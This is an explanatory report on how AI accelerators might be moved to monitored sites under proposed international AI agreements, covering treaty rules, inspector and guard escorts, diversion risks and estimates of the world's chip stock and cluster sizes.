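# Escorting the world's AI accelerators to monitored sites: how many shipments, how many guards, at what cost

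## Why AI chips would be moved, and what an escort is

AI chips are the processors that companies and laboratories use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Some proposed international agreements would have governments gather these chips into a limited number of declared sites, where inspectors could monitor how their owners use them. Most of the world's stock is already in large data centres, which could become declared sites without moving the chips. The rest is in smaller rooms belonging to start-ups, universities and ordinary firms, and much of it would have to be moved by truck.

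No agreement of this kind is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). President Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

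*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does, however, contain a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would need to check that nobody was doing so in secret. Owners could probably bypass any monitoring that relied on the security features of today's chips, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access. Inspectors can cover only a limited number of sites, so the chips would have to be gathered together. Gathered chips are also easier to watch from outside and easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. Whether chips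 need to move at all is disputed. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would instead fit verification hardware into existing data centres.

### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A server is a metal case that holds several accelerators together with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, commonly comes eight to a server. A rack is a steel cabinet, about as tall as a person or a little taller, that holds servers. In some newer designs, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the whole rack behaves as one machine with 72 accelerators. A cluster is a set of servers wired together to work on the same task, and it can be small enough to fit in a cupboard or large enough to fill several buildings.

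Because accelerators differ greatly in speed, the drafters count computing capacity rather than chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, which they set at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A newer accelerator may count as two or more H100-equivalents, and an older one as a fraction of one. The unit suits a treaty about training AI models but is little help in planning transport, because the space accelerators take up in a truck doesn't depend on their speed.

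### The rules for moving a chip

The obligation to consolidate applies to any set of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues call a "covered chip cluster". Chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore exempt, but adding a third would bring all three under the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. A secret cluster just under the limit would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

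MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) later tightened the definition by adding a second test, under which a set of chips is also a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to accelerators. The aim was to stop an evader from spreading a training run over many small nodes, each below the old threshold. The new test covers some ordinary equipment, such as a pair of eight-chip Nvidia H200 servers. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80, so the pair was not covered by the 2025 wording but is covered now. Each such change adds small shipments to the escort workload, because small clusters are the ones that would be moved.

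Suppose a company has 25 eight-chip servers, or 200 H100s, in a rented room. Under Article V of the draft, its government has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate the cluster, inventory it and move it to a declared facility. The government must also record the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnects and, where available, serial numbers in a register. It must notify the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's secretariat, at least 14 days before the truck leaves, and the secretariat must approve the transfer. Inspectors may observe the move. The secretariat may ask for chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage, and inspectors are entitled to timely access to both buildings and to transport hubs. If the truck crosses a border, the sending and receiving governments arrange routing, custody and receipt with the secretariat. In an emergency,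 a government may move chips first and report as soon as it can.

Other states monitor all this, and their monitoring includes "accompaniment of domestic authorities during transfers and inspection". However, Article V does not require anyone to travel with a shipment. Notice and approval are compulsory, but inspectors have a right to observe that they need not use, and the secretariat may choose whether to demand custody records.

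The notice rule and the register would both cause problems in practice. Read literally, the notice rule applies to any planned transfer of AI chips, however small, although the same article lets holdings below the threshold stay where they are. A dealer would have to wait two weeks for permission to send one accelerator across town. Scher and colleagues do give sales and transfers between member states a presumption of approval, so the secretariat could perhaps clear small ones in bulk, but the text does not provide for that. Governments have 120 days to submit the register, which is also the deadline for finishing consolidation, so many trucks could leave before the secretariat has an inventory to check their loads against. An inspector at the loading dock would then have only the owner's list and any sales records the manufacturers had handed over.

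Chips would keep moving after the first round. The secretariat can ask a state to consolidate its chips further if they are in too many places to monitor. New accelerators would be tracked from the factory until technicians install them in a declared site. Broken and surplus ones would have to be transported for supervised destruction.

### Two deadlines

Article V sets one deadline for everything, but in Appendix D, on locating and consolidating chips, Scher and colleagues lay out a staged timetable. It begins with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

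| Date | Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | Monitoring begins, usually with the chips left in place; staff go to the major sites to stop anyone smuggling chips out |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | Authorities have located these clusters and begun monitoring them |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | Monitoring covers these too; clusters below 1,000 are on the move to secured facilities, and inspectors accompany "all major chip transfers" |
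| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | Authorities finish tracking down the smallest covered clusters |

The 120 days in Article V do not match the two years in the appendix. The two could be reconciled if the article sets the deadline for owners who come forward and the appendix sets the schedule for finding those who do not. The appendix gives this reading some support, since it has owners report every covered cluster by day 100. But Article V applies to all covered clusters without exception, and the commentary on it says consolidation could take longer if the receiving sites first have to build more capacity. The commentary also suggests a staged alternative, with clusters above 100,000 declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but acknowledges that stages give a cheating state more time to hide chips.

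The discrepancy matters for planning escorts because moving the clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents over two years instead of 120 days would cut average daily departures by a factor of six.

Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored facilities in place, provided that governments can secure them, and clusters below 1,000 must move. The appendix gives no general rule for those in between. Presumably each would stay or move depending on how well inspectors could monitor it there. The appendix also does not define "major". The clusters being moved at day 100 all have fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, so nearly every truck could travel unaccompanied if the word is read strictly, and none could if it is read loosely.

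### Accompaniment and armed escort

The word "escort" covers two very different jobs. In accompaniment, unarmed inspectors travel with a shipment, or observe it at both ends, to confirm that everything that left also arrived. In an armed escort, guards travel with the shipment to stop anyone from taking it.

Accompaniment by a foreign inspector guards against cheating by the chips' owner or by a state. For example, a government could declare and load 200 accelerators, then have its people swap 20 of them for dead boards at a depot along the way. The driver, the guards and the local police all answer to that government or to the firm, so none of them can be relied on to report the swap. An inspector who reads the serial numbers at loading, seals the doors, and reads the numbers again on arrival would very likely catch it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods gives inspectors similar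 work inside data centres, where they would count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras. Chain of custody is the paperwork for the same job. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it consists of firms documenting each transfer and each period of storage.

Inspectors may not need to ride in the truck. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment at nuclear facilities, and a good seal can partly replace an inspector on board. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors posted outside former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles, and in some cases X-ray them, without climbing in. That approach would work poorly for AI chips. A missile is hard to hide in a truck, but one person can carry an accelerator, and removing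 twenty from a full load would barely change the truck's weight. So someone has to open at least a sample of the boxes and read the labels.

Thieves don't care about the register and need only the chips and a buyer. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. That is evidence of buyers, not of hijackings, but buyers make hijacking profitable. An inspector can do little about a robbery except report it, but guards can deter thieves or delay them until the police arrive.

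Guards are equally useless against the other threat, that the host government wants the chips for itself. It can order its own guards to drive somewhere else, and they would then protect the diverted shipment. Theft by an insider, such as a driver who sells part of the load, is the only case where both guarding and inspection help, since the guards may prevent it and the inspector's count will reveal it.

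Article V provides for inspectors, records and access but does not mention guards. Where the appendix has inspectors accompany transfers, the stated purpose is accurate accounting. Protecting the chips on the road would presumably fall to the owner or the host government, as it does for valuable freight today. An estimate of the escort workload has to treat inspectors and armed guards separately, because the agreement provides, however loosely, for inspectors to accompany shipments, while armed guards would be an addition that someone would have to justify for each type of load.

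It is also unsettled who the inspectors would work for. In the MIRI draft agreement, member states monitor one another, with the secretariat coordinating, and the United States and China each run their own verification efforts. Chinese inspectors might therefore accompany an American shipment, and inspectors from both countries might accompany a shipment in a third country. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the task to a single international agency, which could send one team.

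### Where the chips would go

What has to travel depends on whether the truck is bound for a working data centre, a warehouse or a destruction site.

Scher and colleagues propose moving most small clusters to data centres. The owner would still own the chips and use them over the network, as cloud computing customers do. The accelerators must therefore arrive in working order with their servers, and usually with the switches and cables that connected them, or even in entire racks. These loads are the bulkiest and need the most careful handling. The receiving site needs spare floor space, electricity and cooling, as well as monitoring equipment such as tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit traffic between chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to have the monitoring equipment in place before the agreement takes effect.

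A warehouse needs much less. The draft has no article on warehouses, but Article VII requires owners to switch off any hardware whose use the secretariat cannot verify, and inspectors or some other approved means must confirm that it stays off. Unplugged servers in a sealed room would meet that requirement cheaply. If the owner expects to use the machines again, they would probably be stored whole. If not, technicians could remove the accelerators and leave the cases, fans and ordinary processors behind. That would save many truckloads, but each truck would carry more valuable cargo and more computing capacity, making it a more attractive target for a thief or a cheating state.

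For destruction, only the accelerators need to travel, and they need no careful packing. A crew could also bring the machinery to the chips, so that no chips have to be moved. Under Article V, the secretariat must approve the method, a certificate records the result, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. Until the certificate exists, a broken accelerator counts as a working one, because a repair shop might revive it. A pallet of failed boards would thus need the same notice and approval as a pallet of new ones. The inspector's job is harder on this trip than on the others, because nobody will look for a chip again once it has a destruction certificate. The inspector therefore has to count the boards that go into the shredder and confirm that they are the ones on the list.

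Article XV requires a state that leaves the agreement to give twelve months' notice. Within that time, the state must either send all its covered clusters abroad, to a place controlled by the coalition's governing council, or make them permanently inoperable. Removal would mean moving the country's entire covered stock by road and across a border. Destroying the clusters on site might need hardly any trucks, but it would still need inspectors at every site.

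## Three views on how much escorting is needed

People who want AI chips under international monitoring disagree about how much of it should happen during transport. The MIRI draft would have inspectors accompany every "major" transfer. Other proposals would leave most chips where they are and monitor them there. A compromise, common with other valuable or dangerous cargo, is to escort the few consignments (goods that travel together in one vehicle or convoy) that matter most and send the rest as sealed, tracked freight.

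The three views differ mainly in emphasis. Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, also wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Lisa Thiergart, which supplies much of the argument for monitoring chips where they already are.

### Inspectors with every major transfer

Scher and colleagues argue for accompanying shipments because they assume that the United States and China will each suspect the other of running a secret AI project, so neither would trust the other's shipping records.

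Verification of this kind also depends on continuous observation. *Mechanisms* describes a two-step method in which inspectors establish where every chip is at one moment, then make sure the chips stay under observation. A truck journey interrupts this, because the cameras at the old site lose sight of a chip when it leaves and those at the new site pick it up hours or days later. An inspector who travels with the load keeps it under observation in between.

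Technology cannot yet replace inspectors. In principle, servers at known places can establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. No signal covers more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine reply from the declared address while the real chip is used elsewhere. *Mechanisms* treats this as the main security problem and concludes that the method probably needs better protection against tampering than chips now have. It would also need newly made chips, or a second processor added beside each existing one. Even a perfectly secure chip could not reply from a truck, where it would have no power or network connection. The server would detect a missing chip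 only when it failed to reply from its new address.

By then the chip might be very hard to find. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because they expect such data centres to be hard to detect and partly because they expect better distributed training methods to let many sites work as one. As an example, they say that groups of about 5,000 chips could be pooled for a large training run. Twenty-five thefts of 200 chips would supply one such group. If they are right, searching for data centres is a poor substitute for preventing the loss of chips.

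Defenders of accompaniment can also argue that the cost of an inspector's wages and a seat in the cab is trivial given the risk. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and they note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Accompaniment is also available now, because any government can put a trained person in a truck, while most of the technical methods in *Mechanisms* need years of research.

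The weak point in the case for escorts is how much they add to a count of the chips at both ends. The count would reveal a missing chip without an escort, though an escort would bring the discovery forward by a day or two and might show who took it. Escorts matter more against a careful cheat who puts the right labels on dead boards, because a label check could pass those boards and only a technician who switched them on would notice. Escorting is therefore worth most where the receiving site cannot test the chips, such as a warehouse or a shredder, and less for a working data centre, where technicians will power up the whole load within days.

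### Leaving the chips where they are

People who want to move as few chips as possible argue that a chip that stays where it is cannot go missing in transit. The MIRI draft would already let the largest data centres keep their chips, so the disagreement is about how small a data centre can be and still keep its chips.

The simplest form of in-place monitoring uses inspectors and cameras. It needs no new technology, and inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them in. In *Mechanisms*, its main purpose is to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors would do much the same work as at a loading dock, but they would do it once, in a room full of chips, and cameras would then continue the monitoring.

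Cameras show that the chips are still there but not how they are used, so the proposals add other equipment for that. One option in *Mechanisms* is to restrict the flow of data in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could keep its fast internal connections but have only a very slow link to the outside, enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that distributed training requires. Owners could keep such a cluster in its own room with little risk of it becoming part of a larger one. But 128 H100s running at full speed could alone reach the MIRI draft's banned total of 10²⁴ operations in about three months, so a slow link would not be sufficient under that draft.

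Network taps can check a data centre's traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the lines to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price upfront, or under $100,000 for a billion-dollar data centre. Tapping the far heavier traffic inside the building is harder, and he expects it to need a gradual introduction. The percentage is also a poor guide for small sites. For the company with 200 H100s, whose chips cost roughly $6 million, it comes to about $600, which would barely cover a technician's visit.

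Guards are a larger problem at small sites. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring equipment that engineers could fit to existing AI hardware, in principle from off-the-shelf parts, and that would keep confidential data inside the building. The design requires physical security, including access controls. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or between four and five full-time employees once holidays are counted. A large data centre already employs guards, but a company with 25 servers in a rented room probably does not, and it would need them for as long as the agreement lasted. Moving its servers once would be cheaper than guarding them for years. The case for leaving servers in place is therefore weakest for small clusters, which are the ones the MIRI draft would move.

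*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about large sites. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would require states to build and install a good deal of new equipment. A few years is much longer than the 120 days in the MIRI draft, so any plan that relies on new equipment also needs a way to monitor the chips until it arrives. Cameras and inspectors are the obvious answer.

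### Chips that vouch for themselves

Some researchers hope to build the monitoring into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a flexHEG, a security processor attached to the AI chip that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and what it will be able to do. In the version that *Mechanisms* describes, the processor sits in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could probably design and test such a device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Technicians could do this on site, so the chips would not have to travel.

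For the existing stock, Aarne and Petrie propose an international body with a registry of chip factories, AI-relevant chips and data centres. Chips without the device would go on the registry, and the body would make sure that nobody was stockpiling them in unregistered buildings. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that some people would keep small amounts of unregistered computing power, but do not expect this to be enough to defeat the controls on the most powerful models.

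This arrangement needs far fewer trucks than consolidation does, since a registry entry can tie a chip to the building it is already in. But it makes heavy demands on the device. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security designs face weaker attackers than a hostile state, and that early versions may be improvised and unsuitable for long-term international use. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply their own security processor and their own enclosure, one inside the other, so that neither side had to trust the other's parts. They also expect attackers to divert chips from a legitimate data centre to a secret one, where technicians would tamper with them. Diversion means that thieves, the owner or a government remove chips from their declared location. So even chips with built-in guarantees would need some protection in transit. But if the enclosure worked, the thief would get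 only ruined hardware, which would weaken the case for an escort.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is harder to classify. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, this time one in which the US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the plan in the scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

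Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the plan's three steps for handling chips. Alexander wrote part of the scenario but speaks for himself in the post. First, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate all existing chips, using the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC to trace those outside the giant data centres. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which auditors from each country may inspect. The planners estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

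Taken literally, "relocate" would mean moving almost the whole world stock. But Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, said in an interview that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is already in large data centres that governments could declare (summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, for the 80,000 Hours podcast), which is hard to reconcile with moving nearly everything. This figure is a share of computing power, whereas the earlier percentage is the share of chips that investigators could find. According to the summary, the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

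The most likely way to reconcile the figures is that an existing data centre can become a whitesite. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan would require data centres to register, admit inspectors and show that they were very secure against cyber-attack. An operator could presumably do all this without moving any chips. On this reading, Plan A is one of the proposals that would move few chips, and the escort workload comes from the last 1%. Of every million H100-equivalents in the world, about 10,000 would move, compared with nearly a million if existing data centres could not become whitesites.

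Plan A also tolerates more loss than the MIRI draft does. Alexander reports the planners' calculation that a government which hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Kokotajlo's argument that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, which would go on improving under supervision. The MIRI draft halts the open projects, so a hidden project would be the only one still advancing, and the same stolen truckload of chips would be more dangerous.

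### Destroying chips on site

Chips remain usable if they are moved to a monitored building or left where they are. Destroying them on site ends their use, but it removes the need for transport and later monitoring, and it takes one inspection instead of one at loading and another at arrival.

The objection is that destroying the 200 H100s in the earlier example would waste about $6 million of working equipment at 2025 prices, far more than it could cost to drive them to a data centre. Scher and colleagues also want to preserve access to current AI applications, and the chips' owners would want compensation. But a chip several generations behind may be worth little on the market and still count towards a covered cluster, and its owner might gladly give it up to avoid the paperwork.

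Kokotajlo would have the data centres built after the deal destroyed if it broke down. Computing capacity would keep growing during a long agreement, and if the agreement then collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much of it. His proposal concerns new data centres, whereas most escort planning concerns old chips, but shredding old chips has the same advantage, because a government that leaves an agreement can bring stored chips back into use within days. But nobody can reverse a mistaken shredding, and an owner who wants to cheat has a reason to hand over dead boards with valid labels. The inspector would therefore have to test the chips before destroying them, which takes longer than reading serial numbers.

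### Escorting the few and tracking the rest

The case for a graded system is that inspectors and guards are scarce and some loads matter more than others. If a van with three old servers gets the same escort as a consignment of 2,000 new accelerators, the consignment may have to wait for an escort that the van is using.

States already grade the protection of nuclear material in this way, according to how much harm it could do. Under the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, an international shipment of more than 500 kilograms of natural uranium needs advance notice and confirmation of receipt. A shipment of more than 15 grams of plutonium needs special precautions, including prior arrangements among the sender, the carrier and the receiver. If it contains 2 kilograms or more, escorts must also keep it under constant surveillance and stay in close communication with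 response forces.

Alexander makes a closer comparison, between the chip trade and controlled drugs. American factories that make drugs such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy them, must register with the government and submit to inspections. The pharmacies must also show that they are secure. Plan A would put similar duties on chip factories, large buyers and data centres, and buyers would need permission to resell. Alexander guesses that this would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to around the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance. He does not discuss trucks, but a system in which every holder is registered gives an unescorted shipment some protection, because the sender's and receiver's records have to agree.

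For accelerators, the ordinary service would combine a seal and a count at both ends with a tracker that reports the truck's position. The tracker would not show whether the chips were still in the truck, and a thief could jam it. A broken seal shows that someone opened the doors but not who did, and a state's technicians may be able to copy a seal. These measures would detect a theft when the truck arrives but do little to prevent it. Whether that is enough depends on what the police could do with a day-old report.

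A threshold also lets owners avoid escorts by splitting their shipments. If every consignment above 100 accelerators needed an escort, an owner who intended to divert some could send 200 in three vans. The secretariat could respond by adding up each owner's shipments over a month, or by opening a random sample of loads. The sample would have to be chosen on arrival, because a cheat who knew in advance that a load would be inspected would leave it alone. Random testing is good at catching a large programme of diversion but poor at catching a single theft. If inspectors fully tested one load in ten, someone who removed chips from 20 loads would have about a 12% chance of escaping every test (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), while someone who robbed a single load would have a 90% chance.

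Past smuggling counts against the graded approach. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, traced 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth about $268,000 each on average, roughly the value of one eight-chip server, and a graded system would leave loads of that size without an escort.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute would disappear if everyone agreed on how many chips have to move. If 99% of computing power is in declarable sites that can be made secure, only the remainder has to be transported, and escorting all of it might be quite affordable. But the job could be up to a hundred times larger if large data centres can't be monitored in place, and a graded system may then be the only practical one. The number of chips to move depends on the size of the world's stock and on its distribution among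 owners, which is much less well known.

The number of loads depends on how the chips are spread among owners as well as on how many chips there are. Suppose the 10,000 H100-equivalents left over from each million are all H100s in eight-chip servers. Inspectors would have 50 premises to visit if each owner had 200 chips, but more than 400 if each had three servers, the smallest number that the MIRI draft covers. The servers weigh the same in both cases, and one truck could collect from several owners in a day. But an inspector has to read the serial numbers at every stop, so the work grows with the number of owners.

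Escorting shipments looks hardest to defend when the deadline is short. Inspectors must be able to tell a working accelerator from a dead one, and a government cannot train many such people in a few weeks. The largest data centres would need the same inspectors in the first days of an agreement, to stop smuggling. An inspector escorting three old servers is unavailable to a site with 100,000 accelerators. A deadline of two years instead of 120 days would ease the shortage. Supporters of the shorter deadline might accept some unescorted trucks in order to finish early.

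The need for escorts also depends on how much harm one lost load could do. At full speed, 200 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's banned total in about two months, and in about eight they could match the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. A thief would take longer in practice, because the servers need power, cooling and fast connections, and no training run uses its chips perfectly. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation each year, so a load lost early in an agreement could become more dangerous the longer it stayed missing. Someone who accepts Plan A's reasoning would accept the loss as a small part of a tolerable 1.5%, while someone who accepts the MIRI draft's would regard it as a possible violation of the whole agreement and would want an inspector in the truck.

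## How many chips would have to move

The number of chips to be moved would depend on how many accelerators exist, how they are spread across large and small sites, and which sites have to give theirs up. Nobody appears to have published a count, so the counts below are calculated from public estimates, with the inputs shown.

There are four cases. In the small-cluster case, only clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents move, the minimum the MIRI draft requires. The mid-size case raises the limit to 10,000, adding the clusters whose treatment the draft leaves open. In the withdrawal case, one country leaves the agreement and sends its whole stock abroad. In the whole-stock case, every accelerator in the world moves, as might happen if governments trusted no existing data centre.

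### The world's stock

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that works out chip sales from company accounts. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia accounts that ran only to October 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) included the rest of the year and put the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times the figure a year earlier.

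The stock's capacity grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so the total would be about 31 million by mid-2026.

This is slower than the 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found for the period since 2022. That average includes 2023, when the first rush for H100s made quarterly sales of computing capacity grow about sixfold in a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The lower rate is the better guide to the next year or two.

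Total sales overstate how many chips are running. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the data centre may not switch the chips on for weeks or months. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025 if the usual gap is one quarter, and only 12 million if it is two. With a one-quarter gap, most of the 31 million sold by mid-2026 should be running by October 2026, so 31 million is a fair figure for the installed stock now, though a two-quarter gap would cut it to about 25 million.

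The MIRI draft also counts unconnected chips, including those not yet installed, so a few pallets of new servers in an assembler's warehouse would be a covered cluster.

The sales totals also include chips that owners have since scrapped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not deduct them, because old chips are a small part of a fast-growing total. That is less true of the number of chips to move, since the roughly 3.2 million accelerators that Nvidia and Google sold before 2024 make up around 5% of mid-2026 capacity but 12% of the physical chips. The totals are too low in another respect, because they leave out gaming graphics cards, which some AI developers use, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Small owners are probably the most likely to use gaming cards, so the omission affects the small-cluster case most.

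### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not publish how many chips of each model it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. It takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for computing products, subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives have told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a weakened chip made for China, in the spring of 2025, which is about 400,000 chips at about $11,400 each.

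An error in the assumed price causes a corresponding error in the chip count. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, the estimated average price is between $25,000 and $32,000, and the lower price gives 28% more chips than the higher one. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, by October, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These estimates are noticeably off for each generation, but the errors nearly cancel, so the combined total is within about 3% of Huang's.

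Other makers disclose less. The estimate for Google's TPUs is based on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a guess at what each chip costs to make. The count of Amazon's chips depends heavily on two data centres built for the AI company Anthropic. They held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* puts that at perhaps half of all those deployed.

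The number of physical chips can differ widely from the number of H100-equivalents. Google had bought nearly 2.3 million small TPU v5e chips by the end of 2024, which together have the capacity of only 450,000 H100s. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Nvidia's specifications. Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's capacity by mid-2026, according to the Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), so about 6 million chips supply that half. The table derives the rest from sales estimates for each model.

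| Chips sold by mid-2026 | Physical chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Nvidia A100, and models made for China | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Google TPUs sold by the end of 2024 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Amazon chips deployed by January 2026 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Later TPUs and Amazon chips, AMD, Huawei | 4 to 8 | 7.8 |
| Total | 24 to 28 | about 31 |

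The last row covers the capacity that remains after subtracting the other rows from the 31 million H100-equivalents, and its chip count assumes an average of one to two H100-equivalents per chip. The midpoint of the total range is 26 million physical chips, or about 1.2 H100-equivalents per chip. Errors in the estimated prices could put the true number somewhat outside that range, so 22 to 30 million is a safer estimate.

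### Who holds the chips, and where

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

Many heavy users of computing own almost none of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI rented nearly all of them from cloud companies, and start-ups and universities rent too. A firm that rents has no chips to ship, so the number of organisations working on AI is a poor guide to the number of sites inspectors would have to visit.

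Ownership does not show where the chips are either, because American companies put some of their data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a separate estimate, based on customs records, that about 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Chinese companies have access to more than that 10%. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing by renting chips in other countries, which a new American export rule is meant to stop. If China left the agreement, the chips it rents in places such as Malaysia would presumably stay there, as would the chips in American-owned data centres in Europe if the United States left.

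Far less is public about individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 of them, the largest with 200,000 chips, and found 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. But Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports that Epoch's cluster data covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total performance. A more recent count, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), finds 460,904 chips of the H100 generation in known clusters, about a tenth of the number sold.

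Known clusters are mostly large, because companies announce their largest machines and governments publish the specifications of national ones. Hardly anybody announces a cluster of three servers. The public lists are therefore least complete for small clusters, which are the ones the MIRI draft would move.

### How much is in small clusters

There is no census of small clusters, so their share has to be estimated from a mathematical model of cluster sizes. The Pareto distribution is the natural choice because it describes many quantities, such as personal wealth, in which a few very large cases hold much of the total. In this distribution, the number of clusters larger than size s is proportional to 1/s^a, and a higher exponent a means more small clusters for each large one.

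The share of capacity follows in two steps. The number of clusters of about size s is proportional to s^(−a−1). Each holds s H100-equivalents, so their combined capacity is proportional to s^(−a). Adding this up from the smallest size m to any size s gives a quantity proportional to s^(1−a) − m^(1−a), and dividing by the same sum taken all the way to the largest size M gives the share of capacity in clusters smaller than s:

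(s^(1−a) − m^(1−a)) / (M^(1−a) − m^(1−a))

The smallest covered cluster has just over 16 H100-equivalents and the largest sites now have roughly a million, so m is 16 and M is 1 million. With a = 0.5, the formula needs only square roots. For clusters under 1,000, it gives (31.6 − 4) / (1,000 − 4), or 2.8%.

The number of clusters comes out of the same model once the total is fixed at 31 million H100-equivalents.

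| Exponent a | Capacity in clusters under 1,000 | Capacity in clusters under 10,000 | Clusters of 16 to 1,000 | Clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1% | 5% | 2,100 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | 6,800 | 670 |
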